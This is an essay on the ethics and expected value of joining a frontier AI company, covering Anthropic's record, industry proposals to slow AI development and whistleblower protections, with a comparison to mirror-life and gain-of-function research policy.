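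The critic's figure is probably too high. Christiano thought that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, and even Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. Shifting ChatGPT's release by a few months should matter less than cancelling it. The critic replied that the gain grows because early products attract money and talent, but Shah explained, in his argument about compounding, why a head start usually doesn't grow unless it permanently raises the growth rate.

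On the earlier estimates of the harm per day, three to five months of acceleration would add between 0.03 and 1.9 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and two weeks would add between 0.004 and 0.18. Anthropic's effect on the pace is justified only if the company has lowered the risk by more than that.

Karnofsky said he had been considerably more negative about starting a careful AI company in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, because he worried about this kind of acceleration. Once the AI boom had begun, he thought another competitor made less difference, though he remained ambivalent.

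### What the founders did before Anthropic

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who had earlier criticised safety teams for improving AI companies' reputations, argued that Anthropic's leading researchers had acted as "moderate accelerationists". The most serious charge concerned their years at OpenAI. Drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, Ellen wrote that Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that he wanted OpenAI to train larger models as fast as possible but delay their release to allow time to make them safe. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot.

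The lead didn't give Amodei the time he wanted. In January 2020 he and several other future founders of Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and computing power. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 that June, sooner than Amodei had intended, and DeepMind put more resources into language models in response. Ellen guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

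As with ChatGPT's release, a product that arrives years early doesn't bring AGI forward by the same number of years. But the argument that somebody else would have done the work is much weaker for 2019 than for today. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, yet its leaders didn't commit fully to large language models until ChatGPT threatened their business. The early scaling work may be the clearest case of concerned people substantially accelerating AI.

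Ellen's essay is less persuasive as an overall verdict. Ellen called it a countercase rather than a balanced analysis, and gave technical safety research almost no weight, partly because Ellen believes nobody can keep AGI under control for long. If that is right, no safety research could have made up for the acceleration. Someone who thinks AGI can be controlled has to estimate what Anthropic's research achieved. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that he would have quit if he agreed with its conclusion. He said he knew a lot that wasn't public, which may be true but doesn't help outsiders judge who is right.

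### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic no longer trails the frontier. Its Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174 on the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one scale. The previous best was 169, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this release raised it by roughly four months of normal progress.

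Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. If OpenAI would have released that model then anyway, Anthropic gave the public this level of capability at most about a week early. If OpenAI hurried because it expected a strong Claude, Anthropic's effect was larger. Outsiders can't tell which happened, but the episode fits Karnofsky's point better than a similar release would have in 2023, because a rival was so close behind.

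Anthropic's promises have also weakened. In its first scaling policy, it promised to define the safeguards for each new level of danger before it reached the level below. In May 2025 it applied its third level to Claude Opus 4 without having publicly defined the fourth, and a spokesperson said that a 2024 revision had replaced the original promise. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the company later changed another of its main commitments. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in marketing. Her main objection is that Anthropic neglects the harm today's AI does, which is different from the acceleration objection. But competition did weaken voluntary restraint, as the theory of races predicts.

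There is also some evidence of a race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own scaling policies soon after Anthropic did. The British government had asked leading companies for such policies before its 2023 summit on AI safety, so Anthropic shares the credit. If the companies revise their promises when they become hard to keep, copying one another achieves less than Amodei hoped.

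None of this settles whether the graduate should work there. Founding Anthropic in 2021 added a serious competitor to a small field, whereas someone who joins in 2026 adds one employee to a race that would continue without them. A person can think the company should never have existed and still think a particular job there is worth taking.

### Can refusal become a norm?

A graduate who quietly refuses to work on AI delays it by minutes. A public refusal that persuades others may do more. Convincing 100 average researchers to leave would delay AI by about 27 hours if companies replace them as usual, and by about five days if nobody does. Since the direct effect of persuading researchers is so small, a norm against building dangerous AI could cause a much longer delay only by changing what investors fund, what laws allow or what the most influential people are willing to do.

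In an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Scott Alexander considered whether AI safety researchers should follow the example of environmentalists, by lobbying for regulation and perhaps showing mild disapproval of friends who took jobs advancing AI capabilities. He compared AI safety to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg gets bored of protesting and becomes a coal baron. Two of the biggest AI safety teams, he wrote, were inside the companies doing most to advance AI.

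Grace summarises his reasons for hesitating. Social pressure would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, mostly in the United States, so reckless developers elsewhere would build the technology first. Coordinating the whole world looked extremely difficult. Safety researchers would also lose friends in the industry whose goodwill helped get safety taken seriously.

Grace thought the last worry had the ethics backwards. She argued that asking AI researchers to be careful doesn't betray them, because they don't want to destroy the world either and have no right to endanger it. Companies might still punish the people who ask, but she thought those people should call that a risk of retaliation, not a failure to cooperate. She also pointed out that most people who could campaign for a slowdown are outside the AI safety community and have no such friendships to lose.

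She was more hopeful than Alexander about coordination, too, because it often works without a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, since everybody can see that it's a bad idea. Few people wear Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them beautiful, because it would look strange. Many countries have stayed away from cloning people or editing their genes without signing an agreement, although these technologies might have made them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

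Sand is a poor model for AI in one respect. A reader of Grace's essay pointed out that developers choose whether to build something 1% better than the current best system, rather than choosing between a deadly machine and nothing. Most of these steps go well and make money, and nobody knows which one will be fatal. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because even if 99 companies decide that the next step is too dangerous, the hundredth can still take it.

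Refusal also has a better chance of working before anyone depends on a technology. In the same discussion, someone compared genetically modified crops, which governments could restrict with little disruption while they were new, with fossil fuels, which the whole economy already depended on. AI was more like the crops in 2022 but is now more like the fuels. Nobody yet depends on superintelligence, or on mirror life in biology, which several scientists stopped working on before anyone had made it.

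Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, thought Grace was asking for too much too soon. In a comment quoted in the newsletter *Future Matters*, he compared the proposal to climate activists in 1950 failing to get money for renewable energy and then proposing an immediate ban on car sales. He thought governments and most AI researchers weren't yet worried enough to support even much less demanding measures, and that people should first gather evidence that would convince them, as climate scientists had done over decades.

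Shulman's comparison was probably right in 2022 but is now out of date. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and cited the fears of "the very people building this technology", Fortune reported. Sanders had called for regulation before, so Coxon doesn't deserve all the credit. But his resignation had an effect that a quiet refusal to join couldn't have had, partly because he had worked there.

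### Does taking part help an agreed slowdown?

The critic who debated Karnofsky in 2023 expected a careful AI company to become an obstacle to slowing down, because it has to attract investors and staff, which is hard to do while telling the world that its own work should stop. Karnofsky thought this was far from obvious, because a rule that slows every company needn't hurt any one of them, and large firms in other industries have often supported regulation.

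Anthropic's record gives each of them some support. In 2024 it declined to support SB 1047, a California safety bill, in its original form. It wanted the state to punish companies after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. It gave the bill qualified support only after amendments, and the governor vetoed the bill. By November 2026 Amodei wanted much stronger rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and giving the government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

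His earlier call for a slowdown, in September, had won support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In 2022 Grace guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown. Several of them now say they are convinced, yet Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November. One possible reason, based on her own game, is that a leader who comes to believe the danger is serious may switch from always building to doing whatever rivals do. That leader will slow down only if the others do too, which is why the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government for help rather than simply asking their employers to stop.

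A 60-day wait would achieve far more than any individual's withdrawal. If it delayed dangerous AI by the full 60 days, it would gain as much time as 5,400 average researchers could by staying away. If each day of delay lowers the risk by 21 to 128 in a million, that would lower it by 0.13 to 0.77 percentage points. The actual delay would be shorter, because companies could continue working with their older models during the wait.

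Companies will also tend to propose slowdowns that they can afford. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. It could survive a 90-day wait much more easily than a pause of several years. Amodei opposes a general pause, though he may have good reasons. The essay *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* also favors slower progress over a complete halt. A reader replied that progress shouldn't continue at a steady rate regardless of how well people understand it, and wanted to wait for broad agreement that scientists understood the most powerful existing systems, which could take far longer than 90 days.

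On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word in a text.

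Four days later Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A company could stay under the limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text. An agreement on the wrong measure could change how companies advance without slowing them down. People who have trained these models are well placed to spot such a loophole, but also to suggest a measure that suits their employer.

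The US administration has mostly resisted. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules to its own advantage. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". In early December the White House announced that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These commitments are voluntary and don't require anyone to slow down.

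Sacks's charge shows a disadvantage of working for change from inside the industry. When the head of a leading company asks for regulation, opponents can say he wants to keep out competitors. Researchers without a job or shares in AI are harder to dismiss this way, though they know less about what the companies are doing. A movement for an agreed slowdown probably needs both insiders and independent researchers.

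Taking a job at a company doesn't commit anyone to defending its pace. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character at Anthropic, and he has also argued for restraint in AI development. For an average researcher, raising the probability of a full 60-day delay by about 1 in 5,400 would offset the 16 minutes lost through their work. An unusually influential researcher would need to raise it by about 1 in 110. If someone's work helps a company resist such a delay, the lost time adds to the harm.

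## A worked decision: a job offer from an AI company

The graduate still has to decide whether to accept the company's offer of a junior engineering job on the team that trains its next model. The job includes no safety work, though the recruiter has mentioned that people sometimes move to the safety team after a year. All the numbers below are guesses, and anyone with a real offer can substitute their own.

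### The break-even benefit

The calculation rests on five assumptions:

- The graduate would supply one ten-thousandth of the field's research effort.
- A 1% rise in effort speeds up progress by 0.4%.
- If the graduate refuses, there is an 80% chance that an equally good engineer takes the job. Otherwise it stays empty.
- Dangerous AI is five years away, and the graduate would stay until then.
- A year of preparation time lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point.

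One ten-thousandth is 0.01%, so the graduate's work speeds up progress by 0.004%. Five years is about 2.6 million minutes, and 0.004% of that is 105 minutes. Someone equally able would probably have done the same work, so the graduate's own effect is a fifth of this, or 21 minutes.

One percentage point per year of lost preparation is about 27 in a million per day, so losing 21 minutes adds about 1 in 2.5 million to the chance of catastrophe. An irreplaceable senior researcher with ten times the graduate's effect would speed up the field by about 0.7 days. To break even, that researcher's work would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 50,000, fifty times the reduction required of the graduate.

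To decide, the graduate also needs to estimate the good they would do. Suppose they keep the earlier guess of 1 in a million, based on a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a bad decision. The table compares the job with one unrelated to AI, changing one assumption at a time. The senior researcher has ten times the graduate's influence and effect on progress.

| What changes | Acceleration | Break-even benefit, in a million | Estimated benefit, in a million | Verdict |
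|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 minutes | 0.4 | 1 | Accept |
| A year of preparation lowers the risk by only 0.1 points | 21 minutes | 0.04 | 1 | Accept |
| A year of preparation lowers the risk by 4.7 points | 21 minutes | 1.9 | 1 | Decline |
| A 1% rise in effort speeds up progress by 1% | 53 minutes | 1 | 1 | Even |
| Nobody else would take the job | 105 minutes | 2 | 1 | Decline |
| The graduate has a tenth of the influence | 21 minutes | 0.4 | 0.1 | Decline |
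| The candidate is the senior researcher | 0.7 days | 20 | 10 | Decline |

The 4.7 points come from Greenblatt's scenarios with six months to two years for safety work. Someone who expects dangerous AI that soon would also have less time to speed it up. With three years left, the acceleration falls to 13 minutes and the break-even benefit falls to 1.1 in a million, still slightly more than the estimated benefit.

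80,000 Hours would object to the assumption about replacement. Its career guide points out that a company usually offers a job to the candidate it expects to perform best, so the runner-up would probably do the job less well. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talent. The charity thinks replacement is usually too hard to model to affect the decision much, and that common-sense morality counts against doing harmful work even if somebody else would do it. A graduate who accepts this should use the row in which nobody else takes the job, and decline.

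The share of effort is uncertain too. According to the guide, training larger models on more data has probably done the most to bring transformative AI closer, while fine-tuning finished models and building products with them has done less. Since the graduate would work on training, one ten-thousandth may be too low.

### Why a tiny harm proves little

Although a harm of 1 in 2.5 million is tiny, the good the graduate does won't necessarily outweigh it, because their influence on safety may be just as small and is much harder to calculate.

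One way to check the guess is to multiply it by the number of employees. If each of 5,000 employees had a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a bad decision, together they would prevent half a bad decision on average, which seems believable for a whole company. But executives and senior researchers have most of the influence, so a new engineer's chance is probably well below the average. If it is a tenth of the average, or 1 in 100,000, the job does more harm than good.

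The graduate's contribution can also be negative. 80,000 Hours warns that an employee who argues badly for caution may convince colleagues that the case for it is weak. One anonymous expert it consulted said that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous, for example if it hides evidence of a later problem or encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. If there is a 70% chance that the graduate lowers the risk by 1 in a million and a 30% chance that they raise it by the same amount, the expected benefit is 0.4 in a million, and the job only breaks even.

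The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* goes further and advises every engineer to refuse jobs at frontier companies, including safety jobs. It argues that most safety work there enables or excuses training ever larger models without solving the hard problems, and that one more researcher probably wouldn't substantially improve humanity's chances. But the improvement doesn't have to be substantial, since raising those chances from 50% to 50.001% would be 25 times the graduate's break-even benefit. The essay's stronger point is that the work may not improve those chances at all.

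Even the more permissive advice is discouraging about this job. 80,000 Hours thinks some safety, policy and security jobs at AI companies are among the most valuable available. It recommends avoiding jobs that make models more powerful, and jobs in areas such as marketing, fundraising and sales, unless the applicant trusts the company enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. It also says that hoping to influence a company's culture shouldn't be a big reason to join. Without that hope, the only points in the job's favour are what the graduate would learn and where it might lead.

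### The best job outside the company

Suppose the graduate also has an offer from a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, as METR and Apollo Research do. The graduate guesses that this work would lower the risk by 2 in a million and hardly speed up the field. The nonprofit's next candidate probably worries about AI too and might achieve 60% as much, so the graduate would add 0.8 in a million. The company job's benefit of 1 in a million, minus 0.4 in a million of harm, comes to 0.6 in a million, which makes it better than a job unrelated to AI but worse than the nonprofit job.

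The gap between 0.6 and 0.8 is much smaller than the likely error in either figure, so the graduate should look for facts that would widen or reverse it, such as how easily the nonprofit could fill the job. According to 80,000 Hours, government bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute find it harder to recruit because they can't match the companies' salaries. If the nonprofit's next candidate would achieve only 20% as much as the graduate, the graduate would add 1.6 in a million there, far more than at the company.

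The company might still be the better place to learn. 80,000 Hours thinks so, and its recent page for people who already work at AI companies, *What should you do next?*, gives examples of what they can do later. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, is now chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. But the charity picked these examples because they went well. *Several promising software engineers* describes a change of mind about joining to gain skills, which came after a colleague pointed out how good applicants have to be. Anyone a leading company hires for research can probably do good research elsewhere already, and according to the paper, the companies offer new staff little mentoring.

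If dangerous AI is five years away and two years at the company would make the graduate 50% more productive afterwards, they would have three years left for safety work, equivalent to four and a half ordinary ones. Starting at the nonprofit at once would give them five. Leaving aside anything they achieved at the company, taking that job first would lead to more safety work only if dangerous AI is more than six years away.

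In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains in unusual detail why he took such a job. He joined in November 2025 although he sees a double-digit chance that the technology will destroy humanity's future. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that in a wiser world nobody would be allowed to build it yet. But he believed he was especially well suited to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He also thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He didn't treat that judgement as decisive, because someone can do good work inside a harmful organisation.

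Carlsmith included the best arguments against his choice. Most of the danger may come from models that disobey such a document, in which case improving it achieves little. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which encourages groupthink and leaves other organisations short of staff, and he accepted that he was making this worse.

One commenter thought the post read like a full justification for refusing the job, and complained that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public speaker. Carlsmith said his main doubt was whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he chose not to explain how he had weighed the alternatives, so readers can't check the most important step in his reasoning. His reasons don't apply to the graduate anyway, because many other engineers could do the graduate's job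 and many safety organisations could use the graduate's skills.

### How the decision can go wrong later

Suppose the nonprofit withdraws its offer and the graduate joins the company. The estimates were based on the graduate remaining equally concerned about the danger for five years, but the job may weaken that concern.

One of the anonymous experts described how this might happen. Someone joins a leading company to gain skills, makes friends with AI researchers and comes to admire what the systems can do. They end up agreeing that the danger is exaggerated, though they never heard an argument that would have convinced them on their first day. Another expert noticed that people at such companies tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected that wishful thinking and the desire to fit in largely explained this. The graduate should be suspicious if their estimate of the risk has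 fallen and they can't name the evidence that lowered it.

However, concern doesn't always fade. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that employees are more worried the more senior they are. That may be partly because the most worried people joined early. Marks was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Someone's estimate of the risk can stay the same while they become more willing to excuse the company for adding to it, so the graduate should also keep track of what they are willing to defend.

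The move to the safety team may never happen. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to applicants for jobs that reduce catastrophic risk, before they had joined. Safety teams also change. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI said it had not disbanded the team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but it didn't dispute that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Employees can notice when their own work has shifted by counting how many hours of the past month went to the work they joined to do.

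Things often go wrong gradually. One of the experts warned of staying in a comfortable capabilities job, being promoted repeatedly and never getting round to safety. Even people whose whole job is safety can struggle to act on their values. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research until February 2026. In a resignation letter quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't say exactly why he was leaving.

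Money can make it harder to leave. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that when Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares there, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Few people would find leaving that easy after four years. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked Carlsmith why he would take shares at all, arguing that somebody who helps judge whether a model is safe shouldn't lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't.

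### What the law protects

The graduate may one day want to warn people outside the company. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, offers some help. It bars employers from enforcing contracts that stop employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

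An engineer's protection under SB 53 depends on what they report, and contractors get none. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can safely report a violation of the law, including a large company's false statements about its safety measures or its failure to follow the safety framework it published. But if the danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear whether that includes someone who trains models, and a court may have to decide. The danger must also be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

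The employee has to report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Journalists and outside evaluators aren't on the list, so SB 53 would be little help in a dispute like the one between OpenAI and Tomek Korbak over his contact with METR. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for a business with revenue above $500 million. The employee can also sue for damages, which may deter the company more.

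Federal law is even weaker for private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed a bill that would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, whether or not it breaks a law, and a version attached to a defence bill would also cover contractors. Both were still proposals in August 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Congress seemed in no hurry to regulate AI. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the next month.

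Better laws wouldn't make whistleblowing a strong reason for a junior engineer to join. *Several promising software engineers* points out that companies tend to reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff. A company that can't fire a known whistleblower can still move them away from important work, so most people get only one chance to blow the whistle. And evidence that alarms an engineer may mean little to a legislator.

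### Conditions for leaving

It is easier to set conditions for leaving before the first salary arrives. The graduate could write down that they will resign if any of these things happens:

- They have not moved to safety work within 18 months.
- The company releases a model that failed its own safety tests, or weakens its published standards so that it can release one.
- The company stops them from speaking or writing about the dangers of AI in their own name.
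- They get an offer that would clearly do more good.

Carlsmith settled what he could say and write before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish anything about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said that being unable to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. A junior engineer has less bargaining power but can still ask for similar terms in writing, and a refusal would be useful to know about before accepting.

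The graduate should also be able to afford to quit. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or its shares lost their value. For someone new to a high salary, that means saving several months' expenses early and avoiding a mortgage that only an AI company's pay can cover. Anyone thinking of passing on confidential information should talk to a lawyer first, and *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* recommends having that conversation in person.

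Friends outside the company can notice changes that the graduate can't. 80,000 Hours advises employees not to let their social life shrink to people whose incomes depend on the company's success. The graduate could give the list of conditions to two friends, including the one who thought the job was a mistake, and go through it with them every six months. One of the anonymous experts liked the idea of spending some years inside AI companies and some outside. A fixed leaving date would make that more likely, because the graduate would leave by default and need a reason to stay.

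At each review, the graduate should redo the calculation for the time that remains. After one year, staying four more years would add 0.32 in a million to the risk and, on the original guess about their influence, bring a benefit of 0.8 in a million. But if the graduate can't name a single decision they have affected, and so cuts that guess to a quarter, the benefit falls to 0.2 in a million. This is less than the added risk, so they should leave.

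## The same test in synthetic biology

A biologist who fears an engineered plague can make the same comparison as the graduate, but the quantities are very different. Leading scientists in mirror life research have given up one of their own goals and asked everyone else to do the same. Scientists have argued for more than a decade about whether making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them is more likely to prevent a pandemic or to start one.

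### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same versions, with right-handed building blocks in DNA and left-handed ones in proteins. A mirror organism would use the opposite versions throughout. Evolution can't produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once, but scientists might eventually make one.

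Some researchers had begun trying to build mirror cells. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, to "design, construct, and safely deploy" them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Researchers were interested partly out of curiosity and partly because of possible medical uses. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so they could make long-lasting drugs, and mirror bacteria might manufacture them.

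In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in the journal *Science*, advising against making mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some of them had long hoped to create these bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They became worried because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might multiply inside the body with little resistance. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack them either. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans.

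They also did not expect careful laboratories to solve the problem. Evolution or human error might defeat any safeguard that scientists built into the bacteria, and other people could copy the method without the safeguard. Medicines might protect some people and crops, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

They recommended that nobody make mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless strong evidence of safety emerges. They said funders should refuse to pay for attempts, and authorities should stop people from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. But they wanted no new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules for drugs, and thought most work on building ordinary cells from scratch should continue. They would also allow research on detection and defences that didn't involve making mirror bacteria or their key components.

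### Who objected

Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin criticised the warning in a news story, according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*. A month after the warning, the British government's chief scientific adviser held a meeting of experts. The meeting notes, published as the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), record more specific doubts. Mirror bacteria might evade the immune system but also be worse at causing disease, and nobody knows which effect would matter more. Some existing antibiotics could treat an infection. The participants also warned that stopping *all* research into mirror life would leave Britain less able to manage the risks.

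These doubts do little to support building a mirror organism. When the likely benefits are small and nobody could undo a mistake, not knowing how the bacteria would behave is a reason not to make them. The participants themselves, two of whom had also signed the warning, wanted funders, researchers and governments to prevent the creation of replicating mirror organisms, with guidelines that allowed work on mirror molecules.

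The two groups did disagree about the rewards. Adamala and colleagues thought drug makers could produce mirror molecules without mirror organisms. Participants in the British meeting said chemists can't yet make some of the most promising ones in large quantities, and that this was a key motive for developing mirror organisms. If the British participants are right, companies have little commercial incentive to develop the organisms now, but that incentive could grow as mirror drugs succeed.

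### What institutions have done since

Most of the response has been advice. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and several charitable funders said they would not support attempts to create mirror organisms, according to Wikipedia. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before the technology becomes feasible. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is preparing recommendations for governments, with co-chairs from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China.

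These bodies are less independent of one another than they look. Two of the four Carnegie co-chairs signed the original warning. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose director also signed it, helps run the Carnegie group and asked the US National Academies to hold their workshop on the subject. A small number of people have persuaded many institutions to pay attention, which is impressive, but the number of worried institutions overstates the number of separate investigations.

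The firmest government measure was a US policy of 20 July on high-risk biological research (United States Government, 2026). It bans federal funding for several kinds of dangerous experiment, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that no government had passed a law against the research itself by September 2026, and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

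### Why withdrawal could work here

In AI, the graduate supplies perhaps one ten-thousandth of the field's effort, and a rival candidate would do most of the same work. Individual contributions to mirror life made up a larger share of the total and were harder to replace. James Smith, director of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate making mirror life from today's starting point would cost $500 million to $1 billion. By that estimate, the two American grants supplied 0.4 to 0.8% of the total, at least 40 times the graduate's share of AI.

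A scientist who declines to work on mirror life is also unlikely to be replaced by a rival. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reported that no research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and that experts think making one would take another 10 to 30 years.

The other steps of the comparison support the same conclusion. Creating mirror bacteria sooner would bring little benefit, since Adamala and colleagues thought other methods could provide nearly everything the bacteria might offer. Careful researchers also can't make the world safer by creating them first, because their success would mainly show others how to do it. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argues that once one viable organism exists, the knowledge to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly.

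Anders Sandberg compared many attempts to stop technologies and found that bans tend to work when the necessary equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, and when one authority can decide and enforce the ban. He writes in *Differential Technology Development* that human cloning has remained rare simply because so few people want it. Mirror life meets the conditions on cost and demand for now, but no single authority could impose a ban. Any of several governments could fund a programme, and it would take only one that was optimistic about the results, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

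The time gained by withdrawing may also run out. Two valuable fields are still bringing mirror life closer, one by making ever larger mirror molecules and the other by trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. The UN board warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so lead more people to attempt it. A chemist who makes better mirror drugs therefore faces the same spillover problem as an AI safety researcher. One proposal from the British meeting was to limit the length of mirror DNA that anyone may make. Drug researchers mostly need short pieces, but a limit would hinder people who want to store data in long ones.

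The episode only partly supports staying out of a field. The warning carried weight because some signatories had wanted to pursue the goal and knew how. They had joined the field, learned enough to assess the goal, and then publicly abandoned it. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, researchers described themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who seldom call for bans. If everyone uneasy about mirror life had avoided synthetic biology from the start, the people left to judge the danger would have been those least inclined to see it. Smith thinks one more person working on prevention now makes a huge difference, since a newcomer could become their country's expert on mirror life policy within weeks or months.

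### Creating a danger in order to study it

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new abilities. Much of it is harmless, but the dispute is about experiments that make a pathogen deadlier, more contagious or harder to treat. Scientists do these experiments to learn how pathogens might evolve in the wild. If they know which changes would let a bird flu spread between people, health agencies can look for those changes in wild viruses and companies can start developing a vaccine sooner.

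The American Society for Microbiology said shutting down several broad categories of this research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather pay for safer buildings and better training than risk prohibiting work that helps detect, prevent and treat disease.

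Critics reply that the laboratory might cause the pandemic it is preparing for. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who later signed the mirror life warning, estimated this risk for research on contagious, deadly strains of flu. Records from American high-security laboratories suggested a 0.2% chance per year that somebody in a given laboratory would catch what they were working on. They assumed a 5 to 60% chance that such an infection would spread around the world. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a roughly 0.01 to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic in any one year. Since such a pandemic might kill anywhere from 20 million to more than a billion people, they estimated an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

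Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose team had made a bird flu that spread between ferrets, objected that average figures from other laboratories ignored the extra precautions in his own. He calculated that the virus would escape from his laboratory less than once every 30 billion years. His objection is fair, but the number isn't believable. He got it by multiplying the failure rates of many separate precautions, and in real accidents one mistake often defeats several precautions at once.

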